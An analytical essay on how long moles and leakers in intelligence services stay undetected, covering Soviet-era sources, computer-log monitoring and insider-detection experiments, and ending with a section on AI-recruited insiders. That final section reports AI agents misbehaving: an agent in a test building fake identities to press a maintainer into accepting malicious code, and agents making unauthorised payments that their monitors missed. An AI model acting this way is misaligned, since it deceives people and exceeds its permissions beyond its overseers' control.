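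Newer research suggests that people overestimate their own willingness to speak up. PERSEREC tried to measure how often people fail to report concerns in *Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019). According to ClearanceJobs' *DoD Underreporting Adverse Information is an Issue*, the study found that underreporting was the norm regardless of how serious the behaviour was, which casts doubt on the focus groups' assurances. Holden, Munro and colleagues (2025) interviewed staff at 16 financial organizations for *The pull to do nothing would be strong*. Some gave contradictory answers about whether they would report a colleague, and employees generally wanted to do so, "but not at their own expense." These results resemble PERSEREC's, although they come from financial organizations rather than intelligence services.

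None of this research shows how much sooner moles would be found if people reported more. Extra reports would mostly concern innocent people, for the same reason that most people who fit a profile are innocent. They would be most useful where investigators could compare them with an access list, as they could have with the colleague's report about Ana Montes.

Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended a short list of behaviours that people must report, with examples, and confidentiality for anyone who asks. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence now offers such a list, according to its *Personnel Security*, limited to serious behaviour that people can recognize with little guesswork. This should bring in more reports like the one about Pollard and fewer about colleagues who are merely unpopular, as Bennett was.

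### Reducing both mistakes

Szady argued that the FBI could not examine every employee's finances just because it might have a mole. He was right, but the FBI could have examined the finances of those with access to the betrayed cases. That would have been much less intrusive for each of them than what it did to Kelley, and it might have turned up the cash Hanssen had deposited in his own name.

Investigators can also protect innocent suspects by looking for evidence in their favour. When Canadian investigators finally examined Brunet, they set out as much to prove his innocence as to identify the mole. If the RCMP had treated Bennett this way, it might have cleared him sooner and moved on to other suspects. If investigators agreed before a polygraph or a sting what result would count in the suspect's favour, they would find it harder to explain that result away.

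Outsiders can help only if they see the weaknesses in a case. In its 2007 follow-up, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General reported that prosecutors now took a full part in espionage investigations. The FBI was making slower progress on another recommendation, to create a central file of worrying information about its own staff. Such a file could have brought Hanssen's security breaches together with Pitts's suggestion. It could also preserve gossip about innocent people, so it would need to include their explanations and the results of any checks.

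The most reliable way to find a mole and clear the wrong suspect is to get evidence from the foreign intelligence service running the mole. The KGB's file did both in the Hanssen case. In Canada, a tip, probably from a Soviet defector, started the search that led to Brunet and so helped to clear Bennett. Hollis's defenders have no comparable file to settle whether he was a mole, because Russia has never fully opened the KGB's archives.

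## How long Western sources lasted inside Soviet intelligence

The KGB and the GRU had moles too, although they watched their staff much more closely than the CIA or the FBI did. In Espionage History Archive's *KGB Foreign Counterintelligence* (2016), former KGB officer Viktor Cherkashin described how an embassy security officer tracked employees who came to work drunk, fought with their wives or went into the city for unknown reasons. If watching staff closely exposes moles quickly, Western sources in these services should not have lasted long.

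Most of the evidence comes from people with an interest in how the story is told. CIA histories tend to portray the agency's sources favorably, while Russian accounts often portray them as greedy or cynical. Cherkashin said that an agent is usually exposed only by another agent, but he helped recruit and run Aldrich Ames, so this view makes his work look more important.

### Twelve officers

The table covers 12 well-known sources. The dates for Kulak, Vetrov, Skripal, Poteyev and some others are the ones histories usually give. The SVR is the Russian service that took over the KGB's foreign intelligence work.

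| Officer | Service and sponsor | Start | End | Latency in years | What exposed him |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyotr Popov | GRU; CIA | Jan 1953 | Arrest, Feb 1959 | 6 | KGB surveillance, perhaps with help from George Blake |
| Oleg Penkovsky | GRU; CIA and MI6 | Aug 1960 | Arrest, Oct 1962 | 2 | KGB surveillance |
| Dmitri Polyakov | GRU; FBI, then CIA | 1961 | Arrest, 1986 | 25 | Hanssen and Ames |
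| Aleksei Kulak | KGB; FBI | 1962 | Death, 1984 | 22 | Nothing in his lifetime |
| Oleg Gordievsky | KGB; MI6 | 1974 | Flight, July 1985 | 11 | Probably a mole in the West |
| Leonid Poleshchuk | KGB; CIA | 1974 | Arrest, Aug 1985 | 11 | Probably a mole in the West |
| Sergei Bokhan | GRU; CIA | 1975 | Flight, May 1985 | 10 | Probably a mole in the West |
| Vladimir Vetrov | KGB; France | 1981 | Discovery in prison, 1983 | 2 | His own actions |
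| Valery Martynov | KGB; FBI | 1982 | Arrest, Nov 1985 | 3 | Ames and Hanssen |
| Sergei Motorin | KGB; FBI | About 1982 | Arrest, late 1985 | 3 | Ames and Hanssen |
| Sergei Skripal | GRU; MI6 | 1995 | Arrest, Dec 2004 | 9 | Unclear |
| Alexander Poteyev | SVR; CIA | About 2000 | Flight, June 2010 | 10 | Nothing before he fled |

The median latency is nine and a half years, with a range of two to 25. Moles in the West betrayed three of the 12 sources and probably another three. Soviet counterintelligence caught two, Popov and Penkovsky. The KGB discovered Vetrov's spying while he was in prison for killing a man in Moscow in 1982. Two were never caught: Kulak died first, and Poteyev left Russia shortly before the FBI arrested ten Russian spies he had helped to expose. Some accounts blame a mole in Spanish intelligence for Skripal's exposure, but Russia has not fully explained it.

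The 18 moles in Western intelligence and security services compared earlier had almost the same median latency, ten years. Seven of the 18 lasted more than twenty years, compared with two of these 12. But half of the Soviet cases ended in a single 14-month period, during the wave of losses of 1985 and 1986. Without that wave, several more might have passed twenty years.

### Popov and Penkovsky

Popov, a GRU major in Vienna, offered his services in a letter he handed to an American vice consul on New Year's Day 1953. He was a careless spy. According to CIA's *The Conformist Who Failed* (2022), he once arrived in West Berlin having forgotten where the safe house was, and had to call his wife for the emergency telephone numbers, which he had left at home. Another time he took the wrong train through West Berlin and had to explain himself to a Soviet soldier. His superior merely reprimanded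 him for crossing the city without permission.

Popov's affair with an Austrian woman caused him more trouble. In late 1958 a drunken GRU officer tried to get into her flat, and the investigation revealed that Popov was still in touch with her. The GRU recalled him to Moscow and dismissed him. In January 1959 a CIA officer misunderstood a signal and posted a letter to Popov's home. KGB watchers saw the officer post it and recovered it from the mailbox.

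The KGB arrested Popov in February but kept sending him to meet the CIA, wearing a microphone. That September he slipped his contact a note saying he was under KGB control. An analysis released by the CIA (2022) concluded that the note was genuine. The note also said his interrogators were very interested in something to do with Marshal Zhukov. Blake had given the KGB a Western intelligence report about a Zhukov speech, and the interrogators probably wanted to confirm that Popov was its source. Surveillance may have led to the arrest, but Blake had given the KGB a reason to look for someone like Popov.

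Penkovsky, a GRU colonel, gave two American students in Moscow envelopes for their embassy in August 1960. He later passed film to Janet Chisholm, a risky choice because Blake had already identified her husband, the head of MI6's Moscow station, to the KGB. The KGB also photographed Penkovsky's other contact, the British businessman Greville Wynne, visiting the Chisholms. Penkovsky had a good excuse for knowing Wynne, since the GRU believed he had recruited Wynne as a source.

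The KGB missed Penkovsky's first exchange with Chisholm, but it gradually became suspicious. Burkett (2022) writes in *The Courier* that the KGB searched Wynne's hotel room in July 1962 and found a shaving-cream can with a false bottom. In September it poisoned Penkovsky, searched his flat while he was in hospital, and found his camera and a false internal passport. It had delayed arresting him partly to learn whether senior officers were involved. *How Penkovsky Was Seized* gives 22 October as the official Soviet date of the arrest.

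### Why Hanssen's first betrayal did not end Polyakov's career

Polyakov volunteered to the FBI in New York in 1961 and later served in Burma, India and Moscow, rising to general. He refused large sums of money and preferred to choose his own methods. National Security Archive's *Interview with Sandy Grimes* (1998), with a CIA officer who had worked on the case, says the agency followed Polyakov's advice on where to hide packages in Moscow. A Russian account translated in Espionage History Archive's *Washington's GRU General* (2016) says he rejected hiding places altogether and used a radio that sent messages in seconds. He probably used both, since Time's *Death of The Perfect Spy* describes hollow stones as well as a transmitter that he set off while riding a tram past the American embassy.

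The Soviet services had several warnings about Polyakov. He betrayed 19 illegals, and his first FBI handler told the National Security Archive that the GRU changed its illegals programme because it was losing too many people. In 1978 a book by Edward Epstein mentioned an American source in Soviet intelligence code-named "Top Hat", the FBI's name for Polyakov. Hanssen gave Polyakov's name to the GRU in 1979, according to lawyers who spoke to the Associated Press (2001). The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General says only that Hanssen identified a long-time FBI source in the GRU.

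Moscow suddenly recalled Polyakov in June 1980, and he retired that year. He then took a civilian job in the GRU's personnel department, where he could read the files of all its employees, according to iofe.center's *Polyakov Dmitry Fyodorovich*. The KGB did not arrest him until 1986, after Ames had named him too.

The delay most likely occurred because Hanssen had sold the name to Polyakov's own service, the GRU. The KGB was responsible for catching spies in the armed forces, so the GRU would have had to tell a rival that one of its generals had been an American agent for 18 years. A source told the Associated Press that the GRU either protected Polyakov or used him to send false information to the United States. The second explanation is doubtful because the GRU is unlikely to have let a known traitor read its staff files in his personnel job, and because his contact with the CIA seems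 to have ended when he went home.

The GRU may also have disbelieved the tip, which came from an FBI agent who would not give his name. The KGB's military counterintelligence officers wanted to investigate Polyakov long before his arrest, but a deputy chairman of the KGB would not allow a deeper check, saying that "an intelligence general cannot be a traitor."

Graves's *Who betrayed BOURBON?* reproduces a different theory by Tennent Bagley, the former CIA officer who came to regard Yuri Nosenko as a false defector. Bagley believed the KGB had originally sent Polyakov to the Americans as a false volunteer. He relied on the word of a retired KGB general, which is thin support for such a large claim.

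The KGB could take time to act even on a tip it believed. Cherkashin said that Ames supplied names without evidence, and that getting enough proof for a trial was extremely hard. The KGB took about a year to arrest Polyakov after Ames named him in June 1985. If the GRU had acted on Hanssen's tip at once, Polyakov would have been caught after about 18 years instead of 25. That would have shortened his spying by much less, because he probably stopped when he was recalled in 1980.

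### Gordievsky's recall and escape

Gordievsky had worked for MI6 for 11 years when the KGB made him head of its London station in early 1985. On 17 May Moscow summoned him, supposedly to confirm his promotion. He feared a trap, but his MI6 handlers had seen no sign of trouble and urged him to go, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Thirty Years Later, We Still Don’t Truly Know Who Betrayed These Spies*.

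When he reached his Moscow flat, he found it locked with a lock he never used because he had lost the key. He concluded that the KGB had searched it. Some days later his boss drove him to a KGB country house, where he ate sandwiches, drank brandy and later woke up half-dressed in a bedroom. Someone had drugged him, and a general told him he had confessed and must do so again. The next day his boss said the KGB knew he had been deceiving it for years. The KGB ended his London posting but kept him on in a less sensitive department.

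The KGB strongly suspected Gordievsky but did not yet have enough evidence to arrest him. He thought it was waiting for him to contact the British, much as West German investigators had left Günter Guillaume in place, hoping to catch him with a courier. Gordievsky contacted the British without the KGB noticing. Following an escape plan hidden in the cover of a novel, he stood on a street corner until a man with a Harrods bag walked past eating a chocolate bar. He then travelled by train, bus and taxi to a place near the Finnish border, where MI6 officers hid him in a vehicle and drove him across, about nine weeks after the summons.

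Gordievsky believed that Ames had betrayed him, but Ames insisted that he had named no important sources before 13 June, almost four weeks after the summons. That date is also too late to explain two other cases. In May the GRU tried to bring Bokhan home from Athens with a false story that his son was in trouble at military school. Bokhan had just heard that his son was doing well, so he fled. The KGB lured Poleshchuk home from Nigeria with news of a flat he could buy for his son.

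Leslie Wiser, who ran the FBI's investigation of Ames, thought another mole might have betrayed Gordievsky. Ames could also have lied, or confused the dates, since he often drank heavily before meeting the Soviets. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that he visited the Soviet embassy on 15 May and received $50,000 on 17 May, so he was in touch with the KGB early enough to have given it a name or a clue.

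### What close watching achieved

Surveillance caught at most two of the 12, Popov and Penkovsky. In both cases the KGB was watching Westerners in Moscow. Routine checks on Soviet officers do not seem to have exposed anyone in the table. The 12 men spied or stayed hidden for a combined 114 years or so, which makes two discoveries a rate of less than 2 percent a year. That figure is only a rough illustration, because some of these cases are famous for how long they lasted.

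At least nine of the 12 officers were also outside the KGB's reach when they began working for the West, because they were posted abroad. Cherkashin said that until 1979, nearly a hundred Soviet embassy employees and their families lived scattered around Washington, and that the KGB could not possibly follow them all. Penkovsky and Vetrov began in Moscow, and neither lasted much more than two years.

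Harsh treatment of staff may have helped Western recruiters. Cherkashin's memoir *Spy Handler*, reviewed by Ehrman (2005), describes how the KGB distrusted any officer whom a foreign service had tried to recruit. Some officers who feared for their jobs went on to work for the Americans. Motorin became an FBI source after he tried to trade vodka for stereo equipment in a Washington shop.

KGB leaders distrusted individual officers but were unwilling to believe that the service had a mole. The former KGB general Bobkov (2015), in *Treachery at Lubyanka*, recalled that nobody at any level wanted to take the possibility seriously. When the cipher specialist Viktor Sheymov vanished with his family in 1980, colleagues first assumed he was ill. They later looked for innocent explanations, even after it was clear that all three had left the country. Bobkov suspected that officers were reluctant to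 look for traitors because they feared being punished for having missed them earlier. Colleagues of another KGB officer, Vorontsov, noticed when he began spending and lending money freely after years of debt, as Ames's colleagues had noticed his spending.

These cases suggest that strict internal surveillance alone did not find established moles quickly, though they do not show that it was useless. Fear of exposure may have stopped many officers from ever contacting the West, and the table leaves out people who never spied. That fear also made some sources less active. By the usual account, Poleshchuk broke off contact after leaving Nepal in the 1970s and resumed it only in Nigeria, so he was dormant for most of his 11 years.

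Short careers are probably missing too. Sheymov worked with the CIA for about half a year before it smuggled him out, and Vorontsov lasted a little over a year. Adding them would lower the median from nine and a half years to seven and a half. Konstantin Volkov lasted about three weeks in 1945, and an officer whom the KGB caught on his first approach to an embassy might have left no public record. But Western services have reason to keep quiet about sources who retired safely, and those cases would raise the median.

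The stated causes are less reliable than the dates, because a service may give a false explanation to protect a source. In 1959 the KGB had good reason to credit surveillance for Popov's arrest, since Blake was still working for it inside MI6. In *A clue or two from Lithuania*, Graves uses a KGB officer's movements to argue that the KGB had identified Popov by November 1958, two months before the CIA posted its letter. The evidence is indirect, but it fits Cherkashin's statement that Penkovsky was the only agent in decades whom the KGB found through his operational mistakes.

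A service can also let an imprisoned mole take the blame for betrayals by one who is still free. Cherkashin has written that the KGB undeniably had a fourth important mole besides Howard, Ames and Hanssen, though he may have been taunting the FBI. Alternatively, the KGB may have found Gordievsky, Bokhan and Poleshchuk on its own, in which case Soviet counterintelligence would account for five of the 12 cases and Western moles for only three. This is unlikely, because the KGB and GRU moved against all three men in the same month, which points to a single informant rather than three separate investigations.

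## Whether computer logs have shortened detection

The KGB watched its own officers closely but exposed few established moles that way. Western agencies now rely on monitoring what their staff do on computers. The logs can help in three ways. First, software can raise an alarm when somebody behaves oddly, and this is the only one of the three that can find a mole whose employer has noticed nothing wrong. Second, after a known loss, investigators can use the logs to narrow the suspects to those who opened or printed the material. Third, once they have a name, the logs can help prove the case.

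The table shows how long ten people went unidentified after they first took material or, in Laatsch's case, first offered it. Most of the dates are those usually given in accounts of the court cases. Several of the ten were leakers or hoarders rather than moles, but they had to get past the same monitoring.

| Person and employer | First known taking | Identified | Time | What led to the person | Part played by logs |
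|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Montes, Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | 1985 | Sept 2000 | 15 years | Search for a Cuban agent | Helped narrow the suspects |
| Harold Martin, NSA contractor | About 1996 | Aug 2016 | 20 years | Odd messages to a security company | None known |
| Leandro Aragoncillo, FBI | Sept 2004 | July 2005 | 10 months | A question from immigration officials | Proof |
| Chelsea Manning, US Army | Jan 2010 | May 2010 | Under 5 months | A report by an online confidant | Proof |
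| Edward Snowden, NSA contractor | Mid-2012 | June 2013 | 11 months | His own announcement | Partial record of what he took |
| Joshua Schulte, CIA | Apr 2016 | Mar 2017 | 11 months | Publication by WikiLeaks | Proof |
| Reality Winner, NSA contractor | May 2017 | June 2017 | 25 days | A news outlet's questions | Narrowed the suspects to six |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard | Early 2022 | Apr 2023 | 14 months | Documents online | Proof |
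| Asif Rahman, CIA | Spring 2024 | Nov 2024 | 7 months | Documents online | Proof |
| Nathan Laatsch, DIA | Mar 2025 | May 2025 | 2 months | A tip about his offer | None known before the tip |

As far as anyone has said publicly, no alarm led to any of the ten.

### Leakers who publish

Winner's case shows how well logs can work once an agency knows it has lost a document. On 9 May 2017 she printed a secret report on Russian hacking and mailed it to The Intercept. At the end of the month the outlet showed a copy to officials. The agency's records showed that six people had printed the report, and that one of them, Winner, had e-mailed the outlet from her work computer. The FBI arrested her on 3 June, two days before the story appeared. Outside experts, not the FBI, pointed out another possible clue, the faint yellow dots that some printers add to each page (Fortune, 2017).

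A case from October 2026 seems to follow the same pattern. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026), the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a contractor with a top-secret clearance, and accused him of repeatedly opening intelligence reports unrelated to his work and passing information to a journalist. EconoTimes' *FBI Alleges Contractor Leaked Information Reflected in Five Classified Reports* (2026) says the complaint matches his access records for five reports with articles that later appeared on Substack. These are still allegations.

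Six people in the table took material that then became public: Manning, Snowden, Schulte, Winner, Teixeira and Rahman. Three of them were identified within about a week of the loss becoming visible, but before that the six had gone unnoticed for a combined total of about three and a half years. Rahman's case is especially useful because some of his leaks stayed private and others became public. In the spring of 2024 he took secret documents home and showed them to unauthorized people without being caught. In October he printed two documents about Israel's plans to strike Iran, which appeared on Telegram the next day. The FBI arrested him less than four weeks later.

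Leakers are not always identified quickly after publication. WikiLeaks published the first cable Manning leaked in February 2010, but the Army did not identify her until late May, after she had confided in a hacker who reported her. In May 2022 Politico published a draft Supreme Court opinion on abortion. At least 82 employees had access to the draft, and some of the Court's printers kept very limited records. The Court's investigators interviewed 97 people but could not identify the source. Lists of identified leakers omit unsolved cases like this one, so they make publication look riskier for leakers than it is.

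### People who take secrets quietly

The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General reported that Montes did not download classified information or look outside her own subject, because she feared constant monitoring of her computer. The office thought that warnings to staff from her employer, the DIA, might have deterred her from copying files. She memorized secrets instead. Monitoring may therefore have reduced what she could pass to Cuba, but memorizing also left less evidence.

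Ana Montes spied for Cuba while working as a Cuba analyst, so she had no need to look outside her subject. An alarm for unusual searches would probably never have flagged her. It would have been more likely to flag Kendall Myers, a Europe analyst who opened more than 200 reports on Cuba.

Computer records are usually said to have helped identify Ana Montes, but it is hard to judge how much. The inspector general's review has a section on the DIA analysts' file system, but the released version blacks out all of that section's text. ClearanceJobs instead credits a clue about a Toshiba laptop, which it says investigators took years to connect to her.

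Martin took far more than Montes and was less careful. Over about twenty years he carried home papers and digital files from the NSA and other agencies, and the FBI found some 50 terabytes of data at his house. The NSA tightened its security after Snowden's leaks in 2013, but Martin continued for another three years. According to the usual account, he came to the government's attention in August 2016 because Kaspersky Lab, a Russian security company, received strange messages from his Twitter account and told the NSA. Nobody has shown that he gave the material to anyone, so the agency had no damage to notice.

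The CIA's review of the Schulte theft reached a similar conclusion. Schulte had copied the agency's hacking tools from a network that wasn't properly monitored, and the CIA learned of the loss only when WikiLeaks announced it almost a year later. The reviewers wrote that if he had given the tools to a foreign state instead, the CIA might still not have known.

Moles who take secrets quietly can also be caught quickly, but usually because of the person they try to give them to. Laatsch e-mailed an offer to a friendly foreign government in March 2025, and the FBI heard about it. An agent posing as that government's representative then arranged for him to leave material in a park. He pleaded guilty in August 2026, according to *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Laatsch had copied the secrets by hand onto a notepad. *Ex-Defense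 Intelligence Agency Insider Threat Officer Pleads Guilty to Espionage* (McClallen, 2026) describes him as an insider threat officer, so he also knew what the monitors looked for. A mole in that job would have much the same advantages as one in counterintelligence.

The best public example of logs exposing someone whose copying had gone unnoticed is Abraham Lemma, a contractor at the State Department. The department reviewed its own security after Teixeira's arrest, and by the usual account this review uncovered Lemma's copying. Prosecutors said he had copied material from dozens of intelligence reports since December 2022 and was in touch with an official of a foreign country, reportedly Ethiopia. The FBI arrested him in August 2023, about eight months after the copying allegedly began. Nobody had noticed a loss, so the logs served to discover the copying, not just to narrow a list of suspects.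 But the department checked only because of Teixeira's case, and most of what Lemma opened had little to do with his job.

### Logs that nobody read

The FBI had an audit trail in Hanssen's time, but nobody reviewed his searches for his own name. In 2003 the inspector general recommended software that would immediately flag improper access to sensitive cases and detect employees checking whether they were under investigation. The FBI replied that changing its old case system "would not be a smart business decision", because a replacement was on the way. It abandoned that replacement in January 2005, and the next one was not due to be fully working until December 2009.

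The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found considerable progress on monitoring in its 2007 follow-up, though the FBI classified the details. But Route Fifty's *Audit* (2007), a trade-press report on a review by Congress's audit agency, called the FBI's network security "still poor" and included the logging and monitoring of security events among the controls at issue.

Aragoncillo's case shows that a log is of little use if nobody checks it. He began misusing the case system in September 2004. On 5 November a colleague walking past his desk saw the search terms "Philippines" and "corruption" highlighted on his screen. She knew that his group worked on terrorism and that he had just visited family in the Philippines, and she reported it that day. The security officer doubted that anyone would misuse the system on a screen facing the room. He walked through the office a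 couple of times, saw nothing odd and never considered an audit. The officer later said that Aragoncillo's past as a Marine and time at the White House might have influenced him.

In March 2005 immigration officials asked the FBI why Aragoncillo was involved in a friend's case. His office suggested he might have searched databases for foreign officials, but believed an audit needed approval from headquarters. Headquarters treated the matter as ordinary misconduct. The security officer took three months to connect it with the colleague's warning.

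The first audit, covering a single month, showed searches outside his duties and regular searches for his own name. By 8 July a second audit had found that in eleven weeks he had downloaded or printed 106 documents unrelated to his work. The FBI opened an espionage investigation five days later. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General said he should have been found significantly earlier. An audit in November would have found him about eight months sooner. He had also passed on secrets from the vice president's office, where he worked until 2002, without being caught there.

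The FBI also decided not to track classified paper. The head of its Security Division argued that employees can carry the most sensitive information out in their heads, so the FBI should spend the money on digital controls instead. He was right that tracking paper cannot stop employees from remembering what they read, but the same is true of digital controls.

### Monitoring since Manning

Manning's leaks led President Obama to order government-wide programmes against insider threats in October 2011. Standards issued in November 2012 required agencies to monitor what users did on classified networks, but agencies were slow to comply. Snowden worked at an NSA site in Hawaii that reportedly had not yet installed the newest monitoring software, and the CIA network that Schulte copied had no monitoring software in 2016.

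In Teixeira's case, colleagues noticed more than computer monitoring detected. The Air Force inspector general reported in December 2023 that members of his unit had known of up to four suspicious incidents. Supervisors had seen him take notes on intelligence and told him to stop his "deep dives" into it. In January 2023, a colleague saw that he was again reading material unrelated to his job. Some members of the unit did not tell security officials everything they knew, partly because they feared the officials would overreact. The unit had no effective way to monitor printing, and he often worked night shifts with little supervision. Access records became useful only after the leaked documents were in the news. They showed that he had opened one of the documents and had searched for the word "leak".

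The Air Force disciplined 15 people. The Defense Department's review, finished in mid-2023, led to a new office to oversee user monitoring across its networks. The government had first required such monitoring more than ten years earlier, so the creation of the office suggests that coverage was still patchy.

### Fraud and computer intrusions

Larger samples exist for fraud than for espionage. Every two years the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners asks its members about frauds they have investigated. Its 2024 survey covered 1,921 cases with a median duration of 12 months. Tips exposed 43 percent of them, and automatic monitoring only about 5 percent. The frauds that automatic monitoring caught had usually lasted about six months, half the overall median. Frauds by senior people lasted longer. In the 2022 survey the median was 8 months for ordinary employees, 16 for managers and 18 for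 owners and executives.

This fits the idea that monitoring shortens detection and that rank delays it, but the comparison with moles is weak because stolen money eventually shows up as a shortfall in the accounts, while a copied document is still in its folder. Monitoring may also catch the simpler frauds, which would have ended early anyway. The survey covers only discovered frauds, so it leaves out undetected cases, as a list of convicted spies does.

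Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, publishes yearly figures on how long outside intruders stay in a computer network before anyone notices. The median fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024. Better logging is part of the reason, but so is ransomware, because criminals who lock a company's files have to reveal themselves to collect the ransom. In 2024 the median was 5 days when the attackers told the victim about the intrusion and 26 days when another outside party did.

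Intruders who come to spy can stay much longer. In September 2025 Google described a campaign, which it linked to China, whose intruders had gone unnoticed for an average of 393 days. Even these intruders are easier to spot than a mole in one respect, because they have to break in and then use an account or a program in a way its owner would not, while a mole logs in with his own password to do his assigned job.

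### Experiments with simulated insiders

Researchers can avoid the problem of undetected cases by planting simulated insiders. The most realistic public test was part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A team led by the contractor SAIC worked with real records from about 5,500 employees of a large company, who together produced about 5.5 million computer actions a day. A separate group invented stories of malicious insiders and inserted matching activity into the records. The detection team then tried to find it.

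The team reported in 2013 that its best method scored 0.979 on a common measure of accuracy, the chance that a randomly chosen malicious case ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen innocent one. In a month, 5,500 people working 20 days each produce 110,000 person-days of records. If the score applies to single days, an average malicious day would have about 2,300 innocent days ranked above it. The top of the list was more useful, because planted activity was 65 times as common among the 50 most suspicious person-days as in the records overall. An analyst could check 50 cases, though most of the planted activity might lie further down.

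Most later studies use invented records from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Division, because companies rarely share real ones. One popular version covers 1,000 employees over 17 months, 70 of them malicious. That is 7 percent, far above the share of moles in any intelligence service, and a group that large is much easier for software to detect. Another version has five malicious employees among 4,000, which is more realistic but leaves very few cases to test on.

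Researchers can now use language models to simulate more varied offices. In *Chimera*, a project published in 2025, models played the staff of a technology company, a finance company and a medical institution, holding meetings and doing routine work while some of them carried out attacks. Existing detection methods averaged about 0.83 on this data, compared with 0.99 on the CERT records, using a score that combines missed attacks and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The drop suggests that much of the methods' earlier success came from easy data.

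These experiments probably overstate how well the software would detect moles, even when the records are real. The planted insiders do something detectable within weeks or months, such as copying files at night before leaving for a competitor. Many of the methods flag a person whose behaviour differs from their own past or from that of colleagues. Montes was already working for Cuba on her first day at the DIA, so her records there contained no innocent period for comparison. No public experiment has included an analyst who reads only what the job requires and writes it down at home.

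### Whether detection has become faster

Logs have almost certainly shortened the search that follows a known loss. In 1991, six years after the CIA's sources began to disappear, investigators were still working from a list of 198 employees who had known about the cases. In 2017 the NSA narrowed its search for Winner to six people within days. Part of the difference is that a leaked document shows exactly what got out, whereas an arrested source could have been betrayed by anyone who had read about him or overheard his name. Logs would therefore have helped less with Ames than with Winner, though they could have shown which files Ames opened.

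There is much less evidence that logs find careful moles sooner. Short cases have become more common among known American spies, but right truncation alone would produce some of that change. Suppose monitoring has not sped up detection since the 2012 standards, new moles have started at a steady pace since then, and each faces a discovery rate of 0.05 a year, or an average latency of 20 years. By December 2026 investigators would have caught only 28 percent of them, after an average of about four years.

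Monitoring may also achieve more than the public record shows. If an alarm stops somebody on the first day of copying, the agency may withdraw the person's clearance without a court case. Agencies have good reason not to explain which alarms work, but they also have reason to publicize successes that would deter others. In 14 years they have not publicly credited an alarm with finding an established mole who stayed within his or her own work.

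## What the record implies for insiders recruited by AI

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case of an AI system recruiting someone inside an institution, so any estimate of how long such a person could work unnoticed has to rely on analogy. The lack of public cases doesn't prove there are none, because an undetected recruit wouldn't appear in the public record.

An AI system could take a handler's place in two ways. An intelligence service could use it to find and manage sources, in which case people in the service would know who the recruits were. Or the system could recruit people for an aim that its developer never intended, in which case possibly no human would know who the recruits were.

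### The nearest evidence

The closest real event to an AI recruiting an insider happened in July 2026, during a test by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. AISI gave AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, a hacking exercise with internet access. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The maintainer refused. AISI had switched off some safety filters for the test, and it is still unsure how far the agent believed the people were real. Like a spy service, the agent needed someone with authority it lacked, but it tried to fool the maintainer rather than recruit an accomplice.

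*Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026) reports on a lawsuit in which the father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, alleges that Google's chatbot Gemini directed his son's actions. Gavalas came to believe that Gemini was conscious and was his wife. In 2025 he went armed to an area near Miami's airport to intercept a truck that never appeared, and he killed himself a few days later. Google replied that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis line. Even if the allegations are true, Gavalas was an outsider with no trusted position to misuse.

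AI agents can also hire people openly. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets agents post tasks, choose workers and pay them, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). The company's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator mentions a laundromat managed by AI. Demand may be thin, though. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing.

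The evidence on persuasion is much better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. On British policy questions, AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

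When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading might matter less to a handler, who can keep talking to a recruit for years. The bigger difference is that participants gave away only part of a £1 bonus, while a recruit risks decades in prison. The experiments therefore don't show how many people an AI could persuade to betray an employer.

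Intelligence specialists disagree about whether AI could recruit insiders at all. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from the American technology-policy group SCSP, imagines AI holding hundreds of conversations with potential sources at once, while a human officer makes the final decision to recruit. It argues that an algorithm cannot build the trust that betrayal requires. Mulligan, a former CIA case officer, is less sure. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), he points out that AI already rivals people at persuasion in limited settings.

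People whom states hire online for single jobs are a more practical comparison, because they too may never meet their handlers. They can be caught very quickly. By the usual account, Dylan Earl organized an arson attack on a London warehouse in March 2024 for Russia's Wagner Group, which he had contacted through Telegram. Police arrested him about three weeks later. An insider who copies documents may go undetected for longer, because copying may not prompt an immediate investigation as a fire does.

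### How each route to discovery would change

About half of the known moles in counterintelligence units and in the Soviet services came to light because of people on the sponsor's side. An AI system acting alone has no officers who might defect or write memoirs. If the lack of such officers removed half of all discoveries and nothing replaced them, a discovery rate of 0.1 a year would fall to 0.05, and a recruit's chance of going undetected for ten years would rise from 37 to 61 percent. But if an intelligence service ran the system, the service's officers could still change sides.

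An AI system has no archive like the KGB's, but its developer or the company hosting it may keep records of its conversations. These records could be even better evidence than the KGB file that identified Robert Hanssen, because they might contain every instruction and reply.

Somebody still has to read the AI agents' logs. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June, but the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. On 26 June, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September. The company has since extended its monitoring, but OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* warns customers that the monitoring can miss problems.

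Someone also has to tell the employer what the records contain. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes how OpenAI discloses incidents of this kind voluntarily, and how outsiders reported one before the company did. The company hosting a model may not know where a user works. If someone runs a model on their own computers, no outside company holds the conversations.

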